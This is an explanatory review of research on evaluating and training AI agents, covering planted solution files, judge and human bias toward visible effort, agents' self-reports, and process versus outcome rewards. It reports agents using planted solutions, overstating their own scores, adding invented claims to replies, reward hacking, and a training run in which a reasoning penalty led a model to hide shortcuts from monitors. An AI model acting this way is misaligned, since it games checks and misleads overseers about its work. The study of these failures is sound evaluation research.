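Engländer and colleagues planted solutions to find out what agents do with what they discover. For two of the benchmarks, they put a complete solution in the agent's working folder, in a file called `solution.sh`. In AppWorld, they added a command described as returning the complete solution. They counted how often an agent came across the solution and how often it opened, ran or called it.

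| Benchmark | Runs that came across the solution | Runs that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79% to 81% | 37% to 50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53% to 98% | 6% to 17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

A judge model checked the reasoning of two models for signs that agents ignored an unexplained file called `solution.sh` out of caution, and found no run in which the agent suspected a trap. In over 96% of the SWE-bench Verified runs where the agent came across the file but did not use it, the agent's reasoning did not mention it.

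Further tests on Terminal-Bench separated finding the file from acting on it. With the ordinary prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the file in 37% of runs and solved 56% of tasks. When the researchers asked the model, as soon as it found the file, whether anything it had seen might be relevant, it used the file in 53% of runs and solved 60% of tasks. When the prompt told it to look for the file and run it, it did so in 95% of runs and solved 82% of tasks. The model could evidently use the solution, so an instruction that only tells it to look misses most of the possible gain.

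Investigating unexpected files is another process measure that can move in the opposite direction from success. When Engländer and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a file-editing tool in one harness, its use of planted solutions on SWE-bench Verified fell from 17.4% to 11.3% of runs, while its success rate rose from 46.9% to 50.9%. This result is an exception to their conclusion that what makes agents more likely to investigate also makes them more successful.

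### Naming a step and naming the goal

An experiment on bugs that had already been fixed shows most directly how an agent can find the right information and still do the wrong thing. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the developers' fix before giving the agent the original bug report. The correct response was to leave the working code alone, though the agent could still add tests or documentation.

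The researchers compared several prompts. One contained only the bug report. Another added two instructions, first to reproduce the bug and then to fix it and check that the fix had worked. A third inserted a line between the two: "If the issue is not present (anymore), report that and don't make changes." GPT-5.4 labelled Claude Sonnet 4.6's trajectories for what the agent had done and noticed.

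| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6: tried to reproduce the bug before editing | Sonnet 4.6: noticed the bug was fixed | Sonnet 4.6: left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini: left the code alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 42.5% | 68.0% | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Reproduce, then fix | 70.0% | 79.5% | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce, then abstain or fix | 81.5% | 81.0% | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The "reproduce, then fix" instruction changed Sonnet 4.6's process but not its outcome. The agent reproduced bugs far more often and noticed the existing fix more often, but it left the code alone no more often than before. The extra line then raised correct abstention by 15 points and noticing by only 1.5. The labels have 80.5% precision and 75.0% recall against human annotation, so the 1.5 points could easily be 0 or 5, but an error of that size wouldn't account for the difference in abstention.

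The two prompts also differ by only one line, so the added length can't plausibly explain the result. But the experiment doesn't purely compare naming a step with naming a goal, because "then fix the issue" is itself a goal, and the wrong one for these tasks. That may be why GPT-5.4 mini did worse with this prompt than with the bug report alone. The experiment shows that agents tend to pursue the goal in their instructions even after finding evidence against it.

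Raising GPT-5.4 mini's effort setting from low to the highest did not have the same effect. When the model was given only the bug report, correct abstention rose from 61.5% to 65.8%, which could be due to chance.

The better prompt also made both models more likely to wrongly leave the code alone when a bug had a faulty fix. The researchers applied such fixes on 150 tasks, so the agent still had work to do. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone on 70.7% of these tasks with the bug report only, and on 81.3% with the abstain-or-fix prompt. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. On ordinary unfixed bugs, neither model solved fewer tasks with the new prompt. Whether a team should use it therefore depends on its mix of reports. With Sonnet 4.6, it would prevent about 15 needless edits per 100 outdated reports but add about 11 wrong decisions to leave the code alone per 100 bugs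 with faulty fixes. Wrongly leaving the code alone may do more damage than a needless edit if a developer then closes the report.

Cheng and colleagues found a weaker hint of the same kind on 41 tasks that come with three or more skills. Giving agents an order in which to use the skills raised success by 0.8 to 8.1 points over giving no order. Adding an objective for each stage raised it by another 2.4 to 3.3 points, a total of 11 more successes in 369 runs. On a receipt-reading task, GPT-5.5 failed every run until the instructions also required it to save the extracted text before building the spreadsheet. It then passed all three runs. In one, it went back to the saved text, corrected the data and rebuilt the spreadsheet.

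### Conditions to test before writing an instruction

These results suggest that an instruction is likely to help when the agent lacks information, omits a useful step, or misunderstands what counts as success. Each of these problems leaves signs in runs without the instruction, and a team can test for each on a few failed tasks.

| Condition | Sign in runs without the instruction | Small test |
|---|---|---|
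| Missing information | The agent guessed something it had no way to look up | Add the fact to the task message |
| Omitted step | Failed runs lack a step that successful runs contain | Have the harness carry out the step |
| Unclear success criterion | The agent found the right facts but delivered the wrong kind of result | State which end results are acceptable and leave the steps as they are |

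As in any test on tasks chosen because they failed, the original prompt needs fresh runs too.

The first condition isn't met when the agent can find the information by reading the project, which may be why instruction files often made no detectable difference. It also isn't met when the information is wrong for the task, as with the template that named another folder.

If an instruction works only by getting an agent to take a step it sometimes skips, it can raise success only in runs that would otherwise skip the step and fail. Suppose 30% of an agent's runs skip the full test suite and half of those fail. Such an instruction can then raise success by at most 15 percentage points, and by less if the agent can't fix the faults that the tests reveal. If a newer model already takes the step unprompted, the instruction can't add anything. Even when a model usually skips a step, telling it to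 take the step may not help. GPT-5.2 almost never wrote test files unprompted, yet telling it to write them produced no net gain.

The third condition is easy to miss because the trajectory can look careful. An agent that reproduces a bug, finds it already fixed and edits the code anyway has still followed the instruction to "reproduce the issue first". If success were measured by counting reproductions, the instruction would appear to have worked. Detecting the problem requires including tasks where the usual kind of result is wrong, such as a bug report that needs no fix.

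## Judges and users who credit visible effort

How careful a run looks doesn't affect its score on hidden tests, but many tasks have no such tests. Someone grading market reports or legal memos has the finished text and perhaps the trajectory, and checking a single figure may mean finding and reading its source. Few graders will do that for 200 runs, so most judge by what they can see, such as the length of the report, the list of checks and the confidence of the closing summary. A judge model (a language model that grades another model's work) is in the same position if it receives only the text.

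An instruction such as "be thorough and list what you checked" makes an agent show more signs of effort whether or not its results improve. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks both with and without that instruction. A grader accepts 90% of the correct results either way. It also wrongly accepts 20% of the 40 failures without the instruction and 35% with it, because a failure that comes with a list of checks is more convincing. The grader then passes 54 + 8 = 62 runs without the instruction and 54 + 14 = 68 with it.

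The instruction appears to add 6 points, although it added none. The grader was right about 83% of the runs, but it would have found no difference if it had made the same errors equally often in both arms. When comparing instructions, a grader's overall accuracy matters less than whether its errors depend on the arm.

### Length bias in judge models

Verbosity bias, or length bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers even when they are no better. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier findings that judge models favour length more than people do, and that fake references and rich formatting sway both models and people. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken dialogue, reports a length bias of 17.3% for judge models and 12.9% for people.

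A preference for longer answers isn't always a mistake, because the longer answer may really be better. Isolating the bias takes pairs with a known right choice. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a simple formula:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter.

A judge that chooses correctly 85% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a length bias of 25 points.

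The same paper measures a related bias in judges that grade answers about images, this time towards answers that look informative. When the more informative-looking answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, the judges chose correctly more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to only slightly above guessing. A judge's measured accuracy can therefore depend heavily on how often the more informative-looking answer is wrong.

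A judge may also be bad at a task without being biased towards length. To separate bias from poor judgment, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures bias only on items that the judge had already got right. This is sensible, but a judge whose verdicts vary between identical runs will get some of those items wrong the next time by chance. This is the same regression to the mean that affects tasks selected for their results. Grading the unchanged items a second time would show how large the effect is.

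### Padding a trajectory

The same approach works for agents. The tester copies a correct trajectory, adds useless steps, such as rereading a file, and asks the judge which version is better. The tester should show each pair in both orders, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. The original reached the same result with less work, so it is better, though a tie is defensible. A judge that picks the padded copy is crediting length.

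*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines "trajectory-length bias" as the rate at which a judge prefers the longer trajectory in this test, and provides software for running it. The paper reports results only for text answers, not for agent trajectories. KC added repeated sentences to ten reference answers in each of four languages. One small judge model, with 7 billion parameters, preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of judgements in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi.

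Each of those figures comes from 40 judgements about ten answers, so the differences between languages are uncertain. The test was also mild, since both levels of padding that KC used add a single repeated sentence by the published formula. The results show that this judge usually resisted a little redundant text, but they don't show how it would respond to forty redundant tool calls.

The closest evidence about agents comes from *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges on pairs of trajectories. In 275 of the pairs, the available tools were irrelevant to the request or the necessary ones were missing. Its error analysis found that judges often penalised efficient, direct answers and rewarded unnecessary tool calls, a pattern the paper calls "Effort Bias". When a tool had failed, judges tended to credit an agent for trying again, even if it repeated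 exactly the same call.

Wang and colleagues don't say how often this happened. Twelve general-purpose judge models chose the better trajectory in 50.5% to 75.6% of the 275 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Not all of their errors reflect effort bias, because the worse trajectories also included invented tool results and unjustified refusals. Length is unlikely to explain many of the errors, since the better and worse trajectories averaged almost the same length (1,363 and 1,358 tokens, including the request and the tool descriptions).

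Someone comparing instructions should also pad failed trajectories and count how many the judge now passes, because passing padded failures is the error that made the useless instruction look good in the invented example.

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and favor short runs. According to *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that can inspect the agent's environment, successful runs on computer-use tasks typically have fewer steps than failed ones, so a judge could score well just by preferring short runs. The benchmark therefore includes long successes and short failures for these tasks.

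Factors other than length also mislead judges. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) shows that an agent's written reasoning can sway a judge even when the agent's actions are unchanged.

### How people respond to explanations and visible work

Longer explanations make people more confident in an answer without making them better at telling whether it is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports two sets of experiments with 301 participants. In the second set, 179 people each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

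The researchers varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Different participants saw the same question with different explanations, so question difficulty could not explain the effect of length.

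People were more confident after a long explanation than after a short one, and more confident after a short one than after none. The Bayes factor for the first comparison was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as probable if length affected confidence as if it did not.

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a correct answer received a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.50. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the evidence moderately favours no real difference between the two.

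Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, like users who can't check an agent's work. The models were older ones (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o), but the result is about how people read explanations, and newer models don't obviously change that. Wording also had a strong effect. "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence, and they distinguished right from wrong answers better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

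People also value a service more when they can watch it work. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, asked 266 people to search for a trip on a simulated travel website. Some got their results at once. The others waited between 10 and 60 seconds, watching either a progress bar alone or a progress bar with a running list of the sites being searched and the fares found. Everyone received the same results. Those who waited rated the service's value at an average of 5.36 out of 7 with the running list and 4.96 without it, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

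In a second experiment, 118 people used two competing sites that returned identical results, one instantly and the other after a wait. The table shows the share who preferred the slower site.

| Wait | With a running list of the work | With a progress bar only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

Buell and Norton connect this to the idea that people use effort as a rule of thumb for judging quality, citing Kruger and colleagues (2004).

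An agent that displays each search and test run as it happens resembles the travel site with the running list. Neither group of researchers studied agents, so their figures can't be used to estimate how much users overrate them. The travel ratings also measured whether people would want to use the service, what they would pay for it and whether they thought others would approve of it. Someone may reasonably enjoy watching the work without believing that the result is better, so a team that asks its developers which version of an agent they prefer is partly measuring that enjoyment.

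### What agents report about their own results

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, found that an agent's report of its own success can be reliable on one task and misleading on another. They gave Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 data from an online word game and told them to model how people play. The agent had to predict each player's next action in half of the 144 runs and build a simulator of whole games in the other half. In each run, the agent had one metric to optimise and reported an estimate of its score. The researchers then scored its submission on games it had not seen.

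The table shows how often each agent's own estimate was too optimistic. Each agent had 18 runs per metric, but the researchers excluded two per agent on the last metric because the simulators broke the game's rules too often.

| Task and metric | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: ranking the possible next actions | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Prediction: probability given to rare actions | 1 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
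| Simulation: matching players' activity (KL divergence) | 83% | about half |
| Simulation: matching how each word differs from the last | no share published | no share published |

He et al. saw no sign that the estimates became more accurate as the effort setting rose, but this is weak evidence because each agent had only six runs per setting on the KL metric. They also warn that in six runs on this metric, Codex reported scores on a very different scale from the evaluation's because it had checked its work in different ways. They therefore treat the comparison as descriptive and not as a formal test of how accurate self-reports are.

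Higher effort made the work look more careful. The median number of candidate models an agent reported considering rose from three at the lowest setting to six at the highest, and the submitted programs grew longer. But after correction for multiple tests, effort did not significantly affect the score the agent was trying to improve, under any of the four metrics.

One of the excluded runs shows how a real check can mislead. Claude Code, at its highest setting, spent $15.37 on a simulator and reported a strong score for it. In 900 evaluation runs, the simulator obeyed the game's rules once. The agent had tracked which letters a player held but not how many of each. Its own check missed the mistake, so a grader who confirmed only that the agent had run a check would have been satisfied.

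Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, found a more extreme pattern. An agent repeatedly revised its work, and a group of simulated users that it couldn't see determined the real score. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, so its claims were no help in identifying the 56% in which the score stayed the same or fell.

A judge model that read the full work, the latest changes and its own past verdicts also did poorly. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made the real score worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the judge could tell from the work whether it had succeeded, it made no false acceptances. The study was a small pilot, but the contrast suggests that the judge erred mainly because it couldn't see the result.

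### The case for looking at the process

When nobody can check an agent's result, its trajectory may be the best evidence available, and grading only results would ignore it. If an agent never opened a source that its research report cites, the report deserves less trust than one whose agent did, even if both read equally well.

The trajectory can also show that an agent succeeded by luck or by improper means. When agents copied the developers' fix from a repository's history, their patches passed the hidden tests, and only the trajectories showed where the code came from.

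Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested how much a judge gains from seeing an agent's steps. The agent worked at a simulated customer-support desk, where it had to, for example, confirm that an order was eligible before refunding it. Mohammadi copied correct runs and inserted one fault into each copy. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. In one of these four, the agent issued a refund without checking eligibility, which could still give an eligible customer the right amount.

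A judge model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with those four faults, depending on the fault. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because the text it read was identical in both cases. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones.

This result supports checking whether the agent took particular required steps, but not counting how many steps it took. A refund issued without an eligibility check is improper however many tool calls the agent made.

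The judge did much worse with real faults. Mohammadi also had a model handle 60 cases itself, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of them. The judge that checked each step flagged 6 of those 13 runs and 4 of the other 47. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13 and 18 of the 47. The gap between the flag rates for faulty runs and other runs was 38 percentage points for the judge that saw the steps and 46 for the one that didn't. There is therefore no sign that seeing the steps helped, though the sample has only 13 faulty runs. In all 13, the agent stopped too early, which also affects the reply. The checker could not detect two of the six kinds of fault.

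Process evidence is most useful for faults that don't show in the result. To use it, the judge has to know which steps the task requires, and for an open-ended research task, perhaps nobody has written them down.

### Remedies for graders

The grader should record a grade for the result before seeing how the agent worked, running hidden tests for code or checking the database for a booking. The grader can then grade the process separately against a short list of required steps. Separate grades prevent an impressive trajectory from making up for a wrong result. They also show when an agent reached the right result improperly, because the run passes on the result and fails on the process.

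Giving a judge access to the environment helps only if the judge uses it well. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of judges for computer-use tasks, cautions against assuming that more tool access makes a judge more accurate. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that inspected a database and both confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows correctly. The one that had also read a false note from a supposed expert scored the run 0.70 instead of 0.99 and failed it. It is best to keep other people's verdicts, and the agent's own, out of what the judge reads.

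#### Hiding length and narration

When a task has no checkable final state, the judge can receive the tool calls and their results without the agent's commentary or closing summary. Cutting exact repeats and step numbers makes the amount of work less obvious. KC's software can show a trajectory with or without the agent's written thoughts, so a tester can grade the same runs both ways and see how many verdicts change.

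An agent may admit in its reasoning that it guessed a figure, and a judge who can't see the reasoning will miss the admission. Mohammadi cites research in which monitors that read a model's reasoning did far better than those that saw only its actions and outputs. A reasonable compromise is to hide the reasoning when grading success and read it when looking for improper methods.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes another remedy, statistically adjusting scores for length. This is risky when comparing instructions, because if an instruction improves the results by making the agent do more, the adjustment removes part of a real gain.

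#### Requiring evidence for each claim

The grader should match each check the agent claims to have run to a tool result. For example, "All tests pass" must be backed by the output of a full test run after the last edit. A claim without such output counts as unsupported, however confident it sounds.

Judges don't reliably check the claims in a reply unless asked. In some of Mohammadi's runs, the only fault was an invented sentence at the end of the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge that checked each step caught one wording of this fault, an apology with a voucher, all eight times. It caught the other three wordings in only one of 42 runs. In most of its explanations for the 41 runs it missed, the judge discussed the reply, and in 11 it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. Separately asking the judge to check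 each claim in the reply might work better, but Mohammadi did not test this.

The judge should be able to answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, which *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends as a way to reduce invented verdicts. The share of "Unknown" verdicts in each arm is worth reporting, because dropping those runs could bias the comparison. For important claims, the judge should repeat the check independently, since the agent's own check may contain the same mistake as its work.

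#### Calibrating the judge on known outcomes

Before using a judge, a team should test it on runs with known outcomes, including some that look good but failed and some that look poor but succeeded.

| Run in the calibration set | Correct verdict | What an error suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Short run that succeeded | Pass | The judge expects more visible work |
| Long run that failed | Fail | The judge credits length |
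| Failed run with useless steps added | Fail | The judge credits extra activity |
| Successful run with a required check removed | Pass on result, fail on process | The judge doesn't examine the steps |
| Successful run with an invented claim added to the reply | Pass on result, fail on the report's accuracy | The judge doesn't verify claims |

Mohammadi's method of pairing each faulty run with its correct original gives a useful measure:

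discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

A judge that flags everything catches every fault but has a discrimination of zero. A smaller judge model in the same study flagged 397 of 400 runs.

The number of correct runs in the set matters too. A judge that raises no false alarms in 100 correct runs could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs are faulty, only 55% of the runs the judge flags would be faulty, even if it catches faults as well as Mohammadi's did.

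The team should calculate the judge's error rates separately for runs with and without the instruction, because a difference between the two rates can create a false gain. It should also repeat the calibration after any change to the judge or the software that runs it. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software, the number of correct runs it flagged fell from 33 in 100 to 23.

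## Training agents on signs of diligence

A judge model that gives higher scores for visible effort can distort a comparison between two instructions. If developers use the same judge to train an agent, the agent learns to produce whatever raises its score, including visible effort.

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks and receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt. Training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. If signs of careful work raise the reward, the agent learns to show those signs, whether or not the work itself improves.

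### Rewards for results and rewards for steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. For example, a coding agent might get 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they don't. A process reward depends on the steps the agent took.

Some process rewards require a step to be correct, while others require only that it be present. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 every time it runs a test. It can collect 1.0 by running one passing test ten times, or by running the full suite ten times and ignoring the failures. A stricter rule gives the 0.1 only if a test failed before the agent's edit and passes after it. If the agent can't change the test, it has to repair something to earn the reward.

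The best-known early work on step-level rewards concerned mathematics, where a person can judge whether each line follows from the last. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that feedback on steps and feedback on final answers led to similar rates of wrong answers on school problems. Correct reasoning required feedback on steps, or a learned model that imitated such feedback. In the best results, 3.4% of the solutions with correct answers contained faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the previous best.

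For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained a model to score solutions to competition math problems, using about 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps. When this model picked the best of many attempts at each problem, its pick was correct for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on final answers. Both models only selected among finished solutions. The model that wrote the solutions was never trained on the scores, so it could not learn to exploit them.

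The *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025) describes an unsuccessful attempt to train a model using a learned reward model that scored each reasoning step. Steps were hard to define and grade, and the model being trained learned to raise its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek instead trained reasoning mainly with rules that checked the final answer.

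Rewarding outcomes that a program can check has since become a standard way to train reasoning models and agents. Process rewards are still used, and several 2026 papers try to make them harder to exploit by computing them with a program or using them only as penalties.

### How a bonus for tool calls can reward failure

Tool calls and accuracy sometimes rise together during training, as they did in *SynPlanResearch-R1*, so a bonus for calls can look like an easy way to raise accuracy. The simplest version is

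R = success + b × (tool calls),

where success is 1 or 0 and b is the bonus per call. The table compares a run that solves its task in 5 calls with one that makes 25 calls and fails.

| Bonus per call (b) | Solved in 5 calls | Failed after 25 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 1.50 | 2.50 |

The runs score the same when 1 + 5b = 25b, which gives b = 0.05. With any larger bonus, the failed run scores higher. A failed run outscores a successful one once b exceeds 1 divided by the number of extra calls, so the threshold depends on how long a run can get. If the harness allows 205 calls, the longest failed run scores higher than the 5-call success with a bonus of just over 0.005.

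A bonus below the threshold can still do harm, because training responds to averages over many runs. Suppose an agent can work in a short style, with 5 calls and a 60% success rate, or a busy style, with 25 calls and a 55% success rate. The average rewards are 0.60 + 5b for the short style and 0.55 + 25b for the busy style. The busy style earns a higher average reward when b exceeds 0.0025, a twentieth of the earlier threshold. At b = 0.01, no failed run in the table scores higher than the solved one, but the busy style averages 0.80 and the short style 0.65.

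The training method can magnify the bonus further. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which all three of the training experiments below use or build on, has the model attempt each task several times and scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose all four attempts at a hard task fail, three after 5 calls and one after 25. With a bonus of b per call, the rewards are 5b, 5b, 5b and 25b. Their average is 10b and their standard deviation is about 8.66b, so the 25-call attempt has an advantage of 15b / 8.66b ≈ 1.73. Because b cancels out, making the bonus smaller doesn't help. With no bonus, a single correct attempt among four would have the same advantage. On tasks that the agent always fails, even a tiny bonus therefore encourages extra calls as strongly as a lone success would encourage whatever solved the task.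 Versions of the method that don't divide by the standard deviation avoid this problem.

A penalty on every call creates the opposite risk, that the agent learns to give up. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, an agent that solves a task in 25 calls scores 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, while one that gives up at once scores 0. Giving up at once scores higher than a 25-call solution whenever the penalty exceeds 0.04 per call.

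### What agents did when extra calls cost nothing

An experiment with chemistry tools produced an extreme case of this. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to answer questions that needed 3.15 tool calls on average. Each question came with a reference list of correct calls. One version of the reward was recall, the share of those calls that the agent made, with no penalty for any other calls.

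The agent learned to make 18.33 calls per question, half of which were repeats. Its calls covered 98% of the reference list, but in 97% of runs it used up its allowance without answering.

This reward did check content, since a call counted only if both the tool and its inputs matched the reference. The agent exploited it because wrong and repeated calls cost nothing. Dariani and colleagues fixed this by also rewarding precision, the share of the agent's calls that were on the list. They combined the two as

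F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the list has three calls. An agent that makes 18 calls, including all three on the list, has a recall of 1, a precision of 3/18 and an F1 of 0.29. An agent that makes two calls, both on the list, has an F1 of 0.80. Under recall alone, the first agent would have scored 1 and the second 0.67.

With three versions of the F1 reward, agents averaged 3.06 to 3.16 calls, and every run ended with an answer. But recall fell, to 90% with the version the researchers preferred. The method also needs a list of correct calls, which most open-ended tasks don't have, and it would give a lower score to an agent that found another valid route.

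Checking results doesn't help if the check is poor. One of the F1 versions also rewarded the agent for reporting the values its tools had returned, but only if they matched digit for digit. Agents reported 92% of the numbers to within 1% but only 57% exactly, so they often missed the reward because they had rounded sensibly. Training was less stable with this version than with the others.

#### Needless calls in successful runs

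Rewarding an agent only for its answer doesn't prevent needless tool calls. GRPO gives every step in a run the same advantage, so a useless search in a successful run gets as much credit as the calculation that produced the answer.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed how this can create a bad habit. They trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a web search, and 500 math questions, which usually benefit from running Python. In one version, every factual question began with a meaningless tag that looked like a reference to a web index. They then tested the agent on school math problems with and without the tag.

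They also tried adding a penalty. A judge model decided whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call cost 0.5.

| Training | Search rate, with tag / without | Accuracy, with tag / without |
|---|---|---|
| No tag, reward for the answer | 1.5% / 0.1% | 86.8% / 89.2% |
| Tag on factual questions, reward for the answer | 40.1% / 0.9% | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| Same, with penalty for unnecessary calls | 0.2% / 0.2% | 92.8% / 88.8% |

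The tag made the agent search on mathematics problems that didn't need it, and the penalty almost completely stopped this. Accuracy on tagged problems rose by 9.8 points, but fewer searches can't explain all of that gain, because accuracy also rose by 4.4 points on untagged problems, where the agent had rarely searched. The penalty also applied to needless Python calls, which may have helped, and some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the penalty cut searches on tagged problems from 22.6% to zero, but accuracy rose by only 1.8 points.

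The penalty is so large that a correct answer with two unnecessary calls scores 0, the same as a wrong answer with none. This was tolerable in the experiment because the penalty applied only to calls the judge thought unnecessary. But if a judge often mistook useful calls for useless ones, the agent would learn to skip them. The judge in this experiment saw only the question and the call, so it could easily miss why a later call had become necessary.

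The researchers added tags that suggested programming to the mathematics questions, but the tags had almost no effect. The agent had made little progress on those questions in training. Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent forms such habits only around a tool it has learned to use well. This implies that a more capable agent may need more checking for these habits.

### When the agent uses tools too little

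Discouraging tool calls is a mistake when the agent already makes too few. Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, studied models that answer questions about images and can run code, search the web or zoom in. Giving an untrained model with 8 billion parameters access to the tools raised its accuracy from 8.5% to 21.0% on one set of search questions and from 15.3% to 42.7% on another.

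During ordinary training, however, the model used a tool in only about 30% of its attempts. On about 40% of the questions where it tried a tool, every attempt with a tool failed, compared with about 25% for attempts without tools. Under GRPO, the model learns little from a failed attempt except to avoid it, so it had few chances to learn how to use a tool well.

The researchers' remedy, AXPO, gives the model more chances at the point where it went wrong. When every tool-using attempt at a question has failed, the method keeps the model's reasoning up to a tool call and generates four new versions of the call and everything after it. It rewards the versions that end in a correct answer and, if there is at least one, also rewards the reasoning that led to the call. It gives no reward just for making a call.

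The table compares AXPO with other changes to the same training, as average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, reward for the answer | 51.9% |
| With a bonus for each tool call | 50.8% |
| With a penalty on tool use | 46.0% |
| With twice as many attempts | 52.4% |
| AXPO | 53.9% |

The penalty lowered accuracy most where the model needed a tool to find the answer. Accuracy fell from 24.4% to 17.4% on a benchmark that requires a chain of web searches, and from 40.1% to 30.4% on one about tiny details in large images. With the bonus, the model scored 1.1 points below the baseline, but repeated evaluations of the baseline varied by about that much, so the difference doesn't show that the bonus did harm.

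Across nine benchmarks, AXPO raised the share of runs that used a tool from 69.0% to 82.9%, and accuracy from 60.5% to 62.3%. The breakdown by type of task suggests that something other than the extra tool use explains the accuracy gain. The averages below are calculated from the published results.

| Type of task | Runs that used a tool | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with figures (3 benchmarks) | 28.1% → 56.2% | +0.6 points |
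| Fine detail in images (4) | 85.6% → 95.3% | +2.9 |
| Web search (2) | 97.4% → 98.4% | +1.3 |

Tool use doubled on the mathematics tasks, but accuracy barely changed. The largest gain on any benchmark was 5.7 points, on the one about tiny details, where the model had already used a tool in 99.1% of runs. A smaller model trained with AXPO increased its tool use from 27.7% to 96.2% of questions on one mathematics benchmark, while its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 76.4%.

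Better tool calls therefore seem to explain more of the improvement than more frequent ones. In support of this, Kang, Diao and colleagues found that the model trained with AXPO was more accurate than the one trained without it even on questions where both used a tool. This held for all three kinds of tool. The overall gain is also larger than the variation between repeated evaluations, although those repeats don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

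### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so the reward depended on what the model wrote about its own work. These shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, such as making a program return the value a test expects without computing it.

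Mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The fuller account is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, this was a small run and not part of any production model. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training, according to the same passage.

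If we treat that 26% as a rise in the number of shortcuts, we can roughly estimate how many a person reading the reasoning would have missed. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89, leaving 11 unmentioned. By the end it would have taken 126 and mentioned 80, so the number left unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled to 46.

In this calculation, the number of openly mentioned shortcuts falls by only about 10%. The separate 61% figure refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Someone tracking those terms would have concluded that the model had become much more honest in its work, when it was probably cheating more.

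Google also looked at a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise in shortcuts, which could have happened anyway if the tasks were easy to exploit. A single small run also can't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

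If a reward gave credit for sentences such as "I checked this against the source", an agent would have reason to write them more often, and writing one is easier than checking a source. Such a sentence might have been a useful sign of checking before training, but it would be a much weaker sign afterwards.

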